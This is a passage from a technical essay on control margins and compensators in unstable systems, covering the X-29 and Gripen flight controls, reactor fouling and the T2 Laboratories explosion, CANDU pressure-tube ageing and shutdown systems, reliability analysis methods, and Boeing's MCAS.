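| Mach 0.26 at 4,000 feet | 1.5 | 1.3 | 49° | 0.20 s |
| Mach 0.70 at 20,000 feet | 2.9 | 1.8 | 45° | 0.09 s |
| Mach 0.90 at 8,000 feet | 5.1 | 2.7 | 35° | 0.04 s |

The last column gives the phase margin as a time, calculated at the frequency where the margin applies. The X-29 met its specification in some flight conditions but not in others. At Mach 0.90, a hidden delay of 0.04 seconds in the loop would have made it unstable. The upper gain margin there was 5 decibels, also below the requirement. Grauer's models support Stein's figure of 35 degrees, but the peak of 2.7 is much worse than Stein's formula gives even for a more unstable aircraft.

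Grauer also disputed the source of the 40 radians per second. In NASA's documents, the first structural vibrations are at about 70, and the computers sampled often enough. The slowest component was the actuator, which began to lag at about 20. In one model, the loop's available bandwidth was about 25 with the actuators and a basic controller. It fell to 16 when he included the sensors and filters, then rose to 40 when he added the part of the control law that compensates for lag. Bode's integral came to the same value in all three cases, as it should. Stein had said that the available bandwidth depends only on the hardware, but here it also changed with the control law.

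Stein and Grauer may have been measuring slightly different things. Stein meant the range over which the hardware responds predictably, and a control law can partly correct a predictable lag, such as the actuator's. Grauer estimated the range that a given controller actually uses. The difference still matters to anyone who wants a limit before the control law exists. Grauer suggests that engineers early in the X-29's design would probably have used the actuator's 20 radians per second. Stein's formula would then have given a peak of 3 and a guaranteed phase margin of only 19 degrees, which might have looked like a reason not to build the aircraft.

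For the X-59, the same approach erred in the opposite direction. The aircraft's worst unstable pole is at about 3.1 radians per second, roughly half the X-29's, but its structure starts to vibrate at about 33 radians per second, leaving less room to compensate for lag. The approach used an available bandwidth of 25 radians per second, guessed from the hardware, which made the aircraft look more robust than Grauer found when he examined models of 203 flight conditions. He concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits, and that engineers should keep using detailed models and simulations with random variations.

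The results from those models were also more reassuring than the peak sensitivities had suggested, and Grauer judged the X-59's gain and phase margins acceptable. However, NASA had found the general military requirements hard to meet in parts of the flight envelope and had worked out lower ones for this aircraft and its mission. The X-59, like the X-29, therefore needed relief from the usual specification. That is defensible for a research aircraft, since the general requirements have to cover the whole life of a military type.

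### Equipment that has to keep working

A phase margin applies only while the controller is running. If the controller of an unstable aircraft fails, in Stein's words, "you eject or you die". He put the failure rate of even the best electronic equipment at one failure every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, which is far too high to rely on a single computer.

Designers install several copies of the flight control computer, called channels, and the aircraft follows the majority when they disagree. A majority vote needs three channels to survive one failure and five to survive two. If each of three channels fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that two fail in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. That figure assumes the channels fail independently, but a mistake in software they share could make them all fail together. To guard against such a mistake, the X-29 backed up its three digital channels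 with three analogue ones that used simpler control laws.

Even the voting is difficult, because each channel reads its own sensors and the outputs never match exactly. Engineers have to decide how large a disagreement counts as a fault. Many control laws add up past errors, so tiny differences between healthy channels can grow until they pass any threshold. A common remedy is to have the channels exchange data and work from identical numbers, but then the links between them have to be as reliable as the channels themselves.

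### The Gripen and the speed of its control surfaces

Saab's JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, had the same arrangement of three digital and three analogue channels. It crashed in February 1989, while landing on one of its first test flights, and again in August 1993, and neither crash began with a failed component. Statens haverikommission's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the Swedish accident investigation board's account of the second crash, attributes both to shortcomings in the control system. In each case the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed.

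Limits on a compensator's strength or speed make stability local, meaning that the system can recover only from small enough disturbances. In *Stability boundaries for aircraft with unstable lateral-directional dynamics and control saturation*, Shrivastava and Stengel studied an aircraft whose fin was too small to keep it pointing forwards. They found that the limited travel of its rudder and ailerons bounded the region of stable flight. Stein simulated his X-29 controller with limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. Small commands produced an overshoot of about 100 per cent before the simulated aircraft settled, but slightly larger ones made it diverge.

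He suggested treating a control surface's speed limit as a loss of available bandwidth that affects only large movements. A surface that can turn at 60 degrees per second can follow a swing of 2 degrees either way at up to 30 radians per second, but a swing of 15 degrees either way at only up to 4. With an unstable pole at 3 radians per second, an available bandwidth of 4 gives a peak sensitivity of more than 10, even with Ω₁ at zero. The formula isn't strictly valid for such large movements, but it indicates how quickly the margin disappears.

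The 1993 crash happened during a display over central Stockholm. The pilot, who had also been the pilot in the 1989 crash, came out of a slow, tight turn and briefly moved the stick fully to the right to level the wings. The aircraft rolled past level. He moved the stick left and forward to correct it, and the control surfaces began to move at their maximum speed. From then on, the aircraft's response lagged further and further behind his stick movements.

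Such a delay can turn the pilot's corrections into a cause of the motion, which engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation. According to the board, a pilot in this situation acts as one more mechanical element in the loop and cannot stop the oscillation by willpower, only by letting go of the stick. In Stockholm, the pilot pulled the stick back to raise the nose while the stabilising system, because of the delay, was also pushing the nose up. The aircraft then needed corrections that were first faster than its control surfaces could move and then larger than they could make. About two and a half seconds after leaving the turn, it was out of control. The pilot ejected unharmed. About fifteen people on the ground reported injuries, and one woman spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

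The Gripen had a warning for control surfaces moving at their maximum speed. To prevent false alarms, the designers had delayed all warnings by about a second without analysing the effect on each one. By the time this warning appeared, the pilot no longer had enough control to act on it. The board compared the loss of control to a cliff, because the aircraft behaved normally right up to the point where it became uncontrollable. The National Academies use the same image for the sudden onset of oscillations that such limits can cause. In an older aircraft, the pilot would have felt heavier stick forces and vibration as he approached that point.

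Ground tests had given an incomplete picture. In Saab's simulations, pilots had great difficulty keeping control once the wing surfaces spent more than about 2 per cent of the time moving at their maximum speed. But when the company compared simulated landings with real ones in similar turbulence, all three test pilots had moved the stick less in the simulator. One scored 2 for stick activity in the simulator and 11 in flight. The simulator did not move, its outside view was simple, and the pilots were in no danger.

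The speed limit may not be the whole explanation. Mitchell, Kish and Seo, in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting*, note that many aircraft with such oscillations seem to have been prone to them before their surfaces reached the limit. The Stockholm flight is consistent with this. The first roll was faster than in rehearsal, and the control system's response to the large stick movement briefly prevented the nose from dropping as the pilot intended. He was already correcting for this unexpected behaviour when the surfaces reached their maximum speed.

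A conventional margin would not have revealed the problem either. The Saab engineers Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson write in *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (1996) that the control system of a fighter like the Gripen typically provides the full 45 degrees of phase margin, but that this margin falls drastically once the control surfaces reach their maximum speed. If the Gripen's earlier control laws had a similar margin, the aircraft met a standard that the X-29 missed, and still crashed twice.

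Saab changed the control laws after the first crash, but a second crash followed. According to FlightGlobal, the next redesign added filters that restrict the effect of stick movements when the control surfaces approach their maximum speed. Stein considered this redesign successful, though in the board's view any function that makes it impossible to exceed the limits of control also takes away some performance. Saab had delivered 30 Gripens by 1996, and the type has been in service for about three decades, although no pilot could hold its airframe steady unaided. Designers can now estimate part of the penalty of such an airframe before anyone has written its control law. Monteiro, Kolmanovsky and Cesnik (2024), in *Controller Agnostic Design Metrics for Stochastic Disturbance Rejection*, do this by assuming a shape for the sensitivity function and requiring it to satisfy Bode's integral.

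## Wear: how a balance shifts over a component's life

The Gripen lost its margin within seconds when its control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and slower commands would have restored it. Wear changes a balance over months or years. The change seldom reverses without a repair, and it can go unnoticed because the system keeps working normally. Unlike the retraining of an AI model, wear also happens without anyone deciding on it.

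Wear can weaken the compensator, as when deposits build up in a cooling pipe. It can also strengthen the hazard. In the RBMK, the reactor type at Chernobyl, steam added more reactivity as the fuel burned up. Both can happen in the same machine, and either reduces the range of safe operating states. A batch size that caused no trouble for ten years may therefore cause an accident in the eleventh.

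### Fouling in a chemical reactor

The Soviet chemist Nikolay Semenov modelled the contest between heating and cooling in a vessel like the one described earlier. He assumed that the contents are all at one temperature, that plenty of unreacted material remains, and that the surroundings, here the coolant, stay at a fixed temperature. Heat removal then rises linearly with the difference ΔT between the contents and the coolant, while heat generation rises exponentially. At a steady temperature the two are equal:

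Ae^(ΔT/s) = hΔT

Here A is the heat the reaction would release at the coolant's temperature, h is the heat removed per degree of difference, and s is the temperature rise that multiplies heat generation by e. With coolant at 350 K (77 °C) and an activation energy of 83 kilojoules per mole, s is 12.25 K, so heat generation doubles about every 8.5 K.

Writing θ for ΔT/s and ψ for A/(hs) reduces the equation to

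θ = ψe^θ.

This is the same as ψ = θe^(−θ), whose right side has a maximum of 1/e, or about 0.368, at θ = 1. If ψ exceeds 0.368, no steady temperature exists, and the contents heat up until the reactants run out or the vessel bursts. Below that limit there are two solutions. The vessel settles at the lower one, and the upper one is the temperature above which heating outruns cooling.

Fouling reduces h and so raises ψ. The table follows a vessel that starts with ψ at 0.25.

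| Cooling lost | Steady temperature above coolant | Runaway starts above | Room between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 K | 26.4 K | 22.0 K |
| 10 per cent | 5.2 K | 23.9 K | 18.7 K |
| 20 per cent | 6.5 K | 20.6 K | 14.1 K |
| 30 per cent | 9.5 K | 15.5 K | 6.0 K |
| 32 per cent | 11.8 K | 12.7 K | 0.9 K |
| 33 per cent | None exists | – | – |

Losing the first 20 per cent of its cooling warms the vessel by about 2 K, which an operator could easily mistake for thermometer error. By then, the margin for disturbances has shrunk by a third. Losing the next 10 per cent adds another 3 K, and losing just over 2 per cent more removes the steady state. A small change in temperature can therefore precede a sudden loss of balance, and an operator who expects the temperature to keep rising at its earlier rate will react too late.

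Engineers can learn more from the temperature if they know s. At the steady state, heat generation increases with θ at the rate ψe^θ, which equals θ, and heat removal increases at the rate 1, so the ratio a/b is θ. At an excess of 4.4 K, the self-reinforcing effect is 36 per cent as strong as the counteracting one, and at 9.5 K it is 78 per cent as strong.

The vessel's controller can hide this signal. As the deposits thicken, it opens the cooling valve wider to keep the temperature constant, so the fouling shows only in the valve's position.

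Wear on both sides of the balance can cause a failure that wear on either side alone would not. If residue from earlier batches speeds up the reaction and raises heat generation by 20 per cent, ψ rises from 0.25 to 0.30. A 20 per cent loss of cooling alone raises it from 0.25 to about 0.31. Both values are within the limit, but the two changes together raise ψ to 0.375, which exceeds it.

### T2 Laboratories

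On 19 December 2007, a vessel at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, exploded while workers were making a petrol additive. *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition*, a conference paper on the investigation, reports that the explosion killed four employees, including a co-owner, and injured 32 people, 28 of them members of the public in neighbouring businesses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009) attributes the explosion to a runaway reaction, probably caused by an inadequate cooling system.

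The board's chemists tested the company's recipe and found two reactions that released heat. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB blames cooling system flaw for T2 blast*, the first was intended, but the second started only slightly above the normal production temperature. Anyone who calculated the vessel's margin from the intended reaction alone would have overestimated it.

Wear may have triggered the accident. The board thought the cooling had probably failed because of a blocked water supply pipe or a faulty valve. Deposits could have blocked the pipe over months, and valves wear out. But debris can also block a pipe suddenly, and the board could not establish which part had failed.

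The evidence about the design is firmer. The consultancy ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023) notes that the cooling system was open to single-point failures, so one blocked pipe or stuck valve could disable it. The Associated Press's *Inadequate Systems Behind T2 Blast in 2007* reports that the plant's equipment also could not contain a runaway reaction, and that the owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, did not know one was possible. Safety News Alert's *Company ignored near misses blast killed four injured 28* reports that the company had already experienced several near misses. Better maintenance might have prevented that day's failure, but the plant would still have depended on every part of its cooling system working during every batch.

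### Pressure tubes in CANDU reactors

In CANDU reactors, wear has led operators to lower the settings of the shutdown systems and sometimes the reactor's power. The fuel and coolant sit inside pressure tubes, and years of heat, pressure and neutron bombardment slowly deform the metal, a process called creep. The tubes sag between their supports and grow wider. Sagging mainly threatens the tube itself, which can touch the cooler tube around it. Widening has more effect on cooling, because the fuel bundles rest on the bottom of the tube and the extra space opens above them. Some of the coolant then flows over the bundles instead of between their fuel rods.

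Fuel with too little water between its rods is closer to dryout, when steam covers a rod's surface and the rod heats up quickly. *History of ROP Margins Erosion and Power Recovery at Gentilly-2* (Vagner, Nguyen and Hotte, 2009) describes how the writers' employer, the utility Hydro-Québec, dealt with this at its Gentilly-2 reactor. A tube that has widened by 5.1 per cent reaches dryout at about 15 per cent less power than a new one.

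The loss depends on whether the flow increases. Pageau and Hotte (2000), in *Gentilly-2 Full Power Operation History and Future Challenges*, cite full-scale tests in which a tube 2 to 3 per cent wider let through 10 to 15 per cent more water at the same driving pressure. The extra water made up for its poorer distribution, so the margin to dryout did not change. At the same flow, however, the wider tube reached dryout at a considerably lower power. At Gentilly-2, total flow fell because deposits of magnetite, an iron oxide, had roughened the pipes. Engineers were using flow to track wear, but the pipes were much rougher than the drop in flow suggested, because the widening tubes had partly offset the effect of the roughening.

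The compensator here is regional overpower protection, which shuts the reactor down when detectors in any part of the core read above a setpoint. Engineers choose the setpoint to give a 98 per cent probability that shutdown comes before dryout in any channel. If dryout begins at a lower power, they have to lower the setpoint so that the shutdown systems, which are as strong as before, act sooner.

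CANDU's designers had allowed for fouling of the steam generators, where the coolant gives up its heat. They also expected some creep and roughening of the pipes, but left both out of their safety analyses because they did not think either would do much harm. At Gentilly-2, which entered service in 1983, the effective setpoint fell from 121 per cent of full power in early 1985 to 112 per cent at the end of 1998. Operators calibrated the detectors to the channel furthest above its planned power, so the detectors read about 107 per cent when the reactor was at full power. The setpoint had to be about 6 points above that reading to avoid false alarms, so full power needed a setpoint of 113 per cent. With a setpoint of 112, the operators often had to run the reactor at lower power.

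Hydro-Québec recovered some of the margin in 1999 by cleaning the insides of the steam generator tubes. This increased the flow by about 5 per cent and cooled the water entering the reactor by about 3 °C. The cooler water alone was worth 3 points on the setpoint. Pageau and Hotte expected further creep and fouling to cancel the benefit of the increased flow by 2002 at the latest.

Engineers recovered more of the margin by measuring the reactor's pressure tubes, because part of the lost margin had been an allowance for not knowing how worn the tubes were. By 2005, they had measured 87 of the 380 tubes, and 93 per cent of those were widening more slowly than the standard equation predicted. Hydro-Québec used such measurements to justify a higher setpoint, although the tubes had not improved.

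Other gains were less clear. The company reduced the required gap between the detector readings and the setpoint from 6 points to 4, after finding that the readings varied little. It also gained about 5 points by no longer counting some unusual control rod positions as normal operation. Operators now had to manually switch to a lower setpoint in those positions. This replaced an allowance that always applied with a rule that operators had to follow, though alarms reminded them.

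Even so, Vagner and colleagues reported that the reactor was limited to about 96 per cent of full power in 2009, and they expected the limit to fall to about 94 per cent by its planned refurbishment. Hydro-Québec closed the plant in 2012 instead of refurbishing it.

More recent evidence comes from units 5 to 8 of Ontario Power Generation's Pickering station near Toronto. Staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2024) found that these units were operating at full power with adequate margins. The staff had accepted an analysis of how ageing affected three kinds of accident, but it covered operation only until April 2025. The company committed to extending the analysis by December 2024. In October 2024, the commission allowed the units to run until the end of 2026, with a limit of 305,000 hours of equivalent full-power operation (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, *Commission authorizes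 Ontario Power Generation Inc. to operate Pickering Nuclear Generating Station*, 2024).

Calendar time alone would be a poor measure of a tube's age, because different kinds of wear accumulate under different conditions. According to slides by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (2018), the tubes corrode whenever the coolant is above about 200 °C, but neutrons damage them only while the fuel is undergoing fission. In the slides' example, the coolant is above that temperature for all 8,760 hours of a year, and the fuel undergoes fission for about 7,890 of them. At that rate, a tube takes almost 39 years to reach 305,000 full-power hours.

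Predictions for such old tubes may have to go beyond the available data. The University of Waterloo's *Degradation Modelling* treats widening as proportional to operating time, at a rate that depends on temperature and neutron flux. Its data came from 328 tubes, measured after 36,000 to 188,000 full-power hours. A straight line may fit that range well and still be wrong at 305,000 hours. Regular measurement reduces this risk. According to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Pressure tubes*, operators inspect tubes every two to three years and use the results to update their predictions.

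Paperwork can also drift. In 2023, inspectors at Pickering found that changes to operating documents had made them inconsistent with the limits the safety analysis relies on. The company corrected this to the satisfaction of the commission's staff. If no one had noticed, operators could have followed their instructions exactly and still taken a reactor outside the analysed conditions.

### Failures that stay hidden

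Because the pressure tubes were in constant use, engineers could monitor their flows and temperatures. Standby protection sits idle, so a failure can stay hidden until the next test.

Suppose that a standby valve fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and that a test every T hours finds any failure, after which workers repair it at once. The chance that the valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when this is small. It rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next, so its average is

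U ≈ λT/2.

This average unavailability is the chance that the valve does not work in an emergency at a random moment. With λ at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, T is 8,760 hours and U is about 0.9 per cent. With a test every two years, U is about 1.8 per cent. The valve fails at the same rate in both cases, but a failure stays hidden twice as long on average.

More frequent testing does not always help. If the valve is out of service for 8 hours during each test, the unavailability becomes λT/2 + 8/T. Yearly tests give about 1.0 per cent, and monthly tests give 1.2 per cent. The best interval is √(16/λ), or about four months, which gives just under 0.6 per cent. Tests can also wear out the part they check, which makes the best interval longer.

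An incomplete test causes a larger error. Workers may confirm that a valve opens without checking that water flows through the pipe behind it. If such a test misses one failure in ten, the missed failures remain hidden until an emergency or a more thorough inspection. Over 30 years, they make the valve unavailable about 2.6 per cent of the time on average, more than three times as much as all the failures the yearly test can find.

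The formula also assumes that λ is constant, so an old valve that has just passed its test is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. This assumption is reasonable for random failures. It no longer holds once seals harden, springs weaken or corrosion sets in, because a successful test shows that the valve worked that day but does not reverse this wear.

For example, suppose that λ stays at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for ten years and then rises by another 2 × 10⁻⁶ every year. In the fifteenth year, the average unavailability with yearly tests is about 4.5 per cent, about five times the figure for the original λ. The test records may not reveal the change in time. At the original rate, ten such valves would together fail about once in six years, so two failures in the same year could be due to wear or chance. To return to 0.9 per cent, the operator would have to test about every ten weeks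 or fit new valves.

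## How engineers decide whether a compensator can be relied on

Engineers analyse a compensator together with the hazard it opposes, the equipment around it and the people who run it, because its chance of failure alone does not settle whether a plant should depend on it. Test records may show, for example, that a standby valve has a 0.9 per cent chance of being out of order. That may be acceptable if the valve has to open once in fifty years and another device can take over, but it is far too high if the valve has to open every week.

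Engineers start with the ways a compensator could go wrong. It may be unavailable when it is needed, as when a pump has no electricity. It may respond to wrong information, such as a reading from a stuck thermometer, or respond correctly but too late. It may also act when it should not, which is easy to overlook. *Safety Systems* (2009), a course text on CANDU design, warns that operators may disable a shutdown system if they fear that it will go off without cause and damage the plant. Some early British gas-cooled reactors had a last-resort system that blew boron dust, a neutron absorber, into the core. Operators had a strong reason not to use it, because nobody could have cleaned out all the dust afterwards.

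Engineers must also know how often the plant will need the compensator and what else is likely to fail at the same time.

### Three methods applied to one vessel

Engineers have several methods for finding such failures, and the chemical vessel shows how they differ. Suppose a pump supplies cold water and a controller adjusts the cooling valve according to a thermometer. Workers add one ingredient gradually. If the temperature passes a limit, a standby valve opens and releases a chemical that stops the reaction. To save money, the designers used the same thermometer for the controller and the standby valve.

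Failure modes and effects analysis works upwards from the parts. The analyst lists every component, every way it can fail and what would happen next. If the pump stops, the vessel heats up and the standby valve opens. If the thermometer reads too low, the controller closes the cooling valve and the standby valve stays shut, so one faulty part defeats both safeguards. The method usually considers one failure at a time, so it reveals little about combinations. An analyst may accept the failure of either the pump or the standby valve because the other still works, without examining what happens if both fail.

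The CNSC suggests this method for checking its single-failure criterion, which requires each group of safety equipment to do its job despite the failure of any one component and any further failures it causes. If there are failures that no test or alarm would detect, the CNSC prefers a redesign that makes them detectable. Without such a redesign, the analyst should assume that these failures have already happened.

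A fault tree works downwards from the accident to its causes. A runaway requires a loss of cooling and a standby valve that stays shut. Cooling is lost if the pump stops, the cooling valve sticks or the thermometer reads low. The standby valve stays shut if it jams or if the same thermometer reads low. Suppose that the pump and the cooling valve each fail once in 10 years, the thermometer fails once in 100 years, and the standby valve jams on 1 demand in 100. Pump and cooling valve failures then cause 0.2 × 0.01 runaways a year, and thermometer failures add 0.01. The total is 0.012 a year, or about one runaway in 80 years. An analyst who missed the shared thermometer would multiply all 0.21 losses of cooling a year by 0.01 and expect about one runaway in 480 years. The thermometer accounts for five-sixths of the risk, and giving the standby valve its own thermometer would remove most of it.

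Engineers use both methods to look for things that break, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents in which everything works as specified. Analysts first draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and with what information. They then ask whether it would be dangerous to omit each control action, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

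Strong cooling early in a batch can be dangerous because it slows the reaction while the workers keep adding the ingredient. Unreacted material builds up, and when the vessel warms again, the material reacts all at once and releases more heat than the cooling can remove. This can happen even when the thermometer is accurate, the valve works correctly and the workers follow the recipe. The vessel was designed on the false assumption that a low temperature is a sign of safety. One remedy is to stop the feed automatically whenever the vessel is too cold.

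STPA does not produce probabilities, so a plant owner cannot use it to estimate whether to expect a runaway in 80 years or 800. A fault tree can provide that estimate, but only for the causes its author thought to include. Engineers therefore often use the two methods together.

### Protection on demand and continuous control

How often a plant needs a compensator also determines how engineers should state its reliability. IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses two measures. If protection acts at most once a year, the measure is the average probability that it fails when called on. If control acts more often or all the time, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour. Each measure has four safety integrity levels, and level 4 is the most demanding.

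| Safety integrity level | Rare demands: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns match at about one demand a year, since a year has nearly 10⁴ hours. At other demand rates, the same hardware can give very different levels of safety. For example, a standby device that develops a dangerous fault once in a million hours and is tested yearly is out of order about 0.4 per cent of the time. If the plant needs it once in 10 years, an accident happens about once in 2,300 years. If the plant needs it every second, each dangerous fault causes an accident, so one happens every 114 years on average.

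An unstable system that depends on a controller belongs in the continuous column, which is why Stein called such controllers operationally critical. A controller that is unavailable one-thousandth of the time is unavailable for 3.6 seconds in every hour of flight. A small deviation of the X-29's nose could double in 0.12 seconds, so it could double 30 times in 3.6 seconds. The aircraft would break up long before that, and before any periodic test could find the fault.

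In a slower system, such as a vessel that takes half an hour to run away after its continuous controller fails, a standby valve has time to act. Each controller failure then places a demand on the valve. If the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and the valve fails on 1 demand in 1,000, a runaway would occur about once in 11,000 years. This calculation assumes that whatever disables the controller does not also disable the valve.

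### The CANDU shutdown systems

CANDU reactors combine continuous control with standby protection, and the positive void coefficient determines how fast the two standby systems must act.

Rouben (2005), in *CANDU Void Reactivity*, estimates that losing all the coolant adds 15 to 18 milli-k of reactivity (1 milli-k is 0.001) with fresh fuel, and 10 to 12 with the mix of newer and older fuel in a core that has been running for some time. Both ranges exceed the threshold for prompt criticality, about 6.5 milli-k. The coolant takes time to escape, so the reactors at the Bruce station in Ontario gain only about 6 milli-k in the first second after a large pipe breaks, and CANDUs whose coolant runs in two separate loops gain 4 or 5.

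*Safety Systems* derives the required speed from when the fuel would melt. The centre of a fuel rod does not melt as long as the net reactivity stays below about 6 milli-k, and the break adds about 4 milli-k per second. The shutdown system therefore has to start taking effect after about a second and reverse the rise by 1.5 seconds. In that first second, the detectors must register the change, the electronics must process the signal, a clutch must release, and the rods must reach the first row of fuel. The two seconds in the CNSC's public explanation refer to stopping the reactor, which takes longer than producing the first effect.

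The self-reinforcing effect also makes the accident easier to detect, because losing coolant raises the neutron level, which instruments can measure very quickly. The ACR-1000 was designed to have a slightly negative net void effect, so the main signs of a broken pipe would have been low flow and low pressure. These take longer to appear, but there would also have been more time to shut the reactor down.

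The 26 or 28 shutoff rods hang above the core on cables. In the other system, compressed helium drives the gadolinium solution, or liquid poison, into the moderator. There is no closed valve between the poison tanks and the moderator, which removes one thing that could jam. But poison slowly drifts down the pipes towards the core, and operators have to flush it back from time to time.

Both systems are far stronger than a large pipe break requires. Fully inserted, the rods remove about 70 milli-k of reactivity, about four times what that break requires, and the poison removes more than 200. A smaller accident sets the requirement for total strength, so checking only the large break would overstate the rods' margin. When a reactor restarts after a long shutdown, it lacks xenon, a neutron absorber that builds up during operation, so operators dissolve poison in the moderator to compensate.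 If a pressure tube and the tube around it burst at that time, clean coolant displaces the poisoned moderator, and reactivity rises over several minutes. On the most pessimistic assumptions, which include the loss of the two most effective rods, the rods have only 5 to 10 milli-k to spare.

A strong shutdown system is of little use if the accident also disables it. CANDU designers keep the shutoff rods separate from the rods that regulate power, a lesson from the 1952 accident at NRX, a Canadian research reactor. They also put the neutron detectors for the shutoff rods and the poison system on opposite sides of the reactor, and run the two systems' cables through widely separated parts of the plant. Complete separation would have taken too much space, so the cables for the shutoff rods share routes with those of the ordinary control system. Each shutdown system has three measuring channels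 and acts when any two signal a shutdown, but a fire in one control-room cabinet could disable all three channels for the shutoff rods. The damage would probably release the rods anyway, but if it didn't, the reactor would depend on the poison system.

About once a week, operators let each rod begin to fall and catch it before it enters the core. This shows that the rod is not stuck at the top, but not that it would fall all the way. Operators test the poison valves one at a time and fire the whole system only before a long shutdown, because removing the poison takes almost two days. According to *Safety Systems*, shutdown systems have in practice been unavailable about 10⁻⁴ of the time, a tenth of what the requirement allows.

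The CNSC requires a safety system to fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, counting all causes. The two means of shutdown must also work in different ways and run on stored energy, such as a spring or compressed gas. Once an automatic shutdown has begun, operators must not be able to stop it. An earlier licensing document, cited in a standard from the Canadian standards organisation CSA Group, required two independent shutdown systems in every reactor licensed for construction after 1 January 1977, unless the regulator approved an exception. The CNSC points out that the Chernobyl reactor, which also had a positive void coefficient, had only one shutdown system.

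The CNSC allows a reactor's coefficients to be either positive or negative. If the power coefficient is positive in any operating state, the designer should calculate a worst-case value covering every permitted state and use it in the safety analysis. Operators should then measure the coefficient at start-up and periodically afterwards to confirm that it is no worse than the calculated value. The designer also has to show that the control system can automatically cope with the coefficient during a wide range of disturbances. The regulator thus accepts a self-reinforcing effect only with continuing evidence of its size, which matters because ageing gradually changes a CANDU reactor's margins.

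### When two systems fail together

Two shutdown systems that are each unavailable 10⁻³ of the time would both be unavailable 10⁻⁶ of the time if their failures were independent. That is about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each system's failures have a cause that disables the other as well, such as the same maintenance mistake. Engineers call this share the beta factor, β. If q is the unavailability of each system, the chance that both are unavailable is

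P = βq + [(1 − β)q]².

The shared failures contribute 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and separate failures that happen to overlap add only about 10⁻⁶. Both systems are unavailable at once for about 27 minutes a year, about 50 times as long as the simple multiplication gives.

| Unavailability of each system | Share of failures in common | Chance that both are unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | None | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
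| 10⁻³ | 1 per cent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 5 per cent | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 per cent | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A third system would barely improve the 5 per cent case if the shared cause disabled it too. Reducing the beta factor helps much more, and so does making each system more reliable, as long as shared failures become rarer too.

The CNSC's guidance recommends that shutdown as a whole fail on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands, and explains that the two means of shutdown may not be completely independent. Two systems that each only just met the individual limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands would miss this target if they shared 5 per cent of their failures. They would need to share less than 0.9 per cent to meet it. Systems that achieved the rate found in operation, 1 in 10,000, would meet it comfortably even with 5 per cent in common.

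Different equipment can still share a weakness. In the CANDU 3, a smaller Canadian reactor design discussed with the US regulator in the 1990s, one shutdown system used rods and the other used liquid poison. But the NRC (1994) describes both as measuring core power, with the rods set to act at a lower level than the poison. If an accident did not raise the measured power as expected, both systems might respond late. The CNSC therefore requires at least two different kinds of measurement that can trigger a shutdown, unless the designer can show that the consequences of a missed shutdown would be acceptable.

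### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the dangerous failure was that a compensator, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), acted when it should not have. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two aircraft. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examines how Boeing had assessed MCAS.

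The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in redesigned housings. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, the engines and housings tended to push the nose up, which increased the angle further. This self-reinforcing effect did not make the aircraft unstable in the way the X-29 was. When a sensor measured too high an angle, Boeing's MCAS system lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and pilots could fly for years without entering the conditions for which it was designed.

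The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS. A failure modes analysis of the sensor would have shown that a falsely high reading makes MCAS push the nose down in level flight. The result can be anything from a nuisance to a disaster, depending on how far the stabiliser moves and how the pilots respond.

Boeing first intended MCAS for medium speeds and later extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Later inquiries reported that the maximum movement per activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. According to the NTSB, after Boeing decided on the low-speed change in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator, and Boeing kept the original hazard ratings.

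MCAS had a limit on each movement of the stabiliser but not on the total. Pilots could stop or reverse a movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. This is appropriate if the nose really is too high, but if the sensor is faulty, the pilots have to counter every movement, and failing once could be enough to lose control. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

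Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under the numerical scale common in aviation, designers must keep major failures below about one in 100,000 flight hours and catastrophic ones below one in a billion. The choice of category can therefore change the required reliability by a factor of 10,000, and it also influences whether designers will accept a single sensor.

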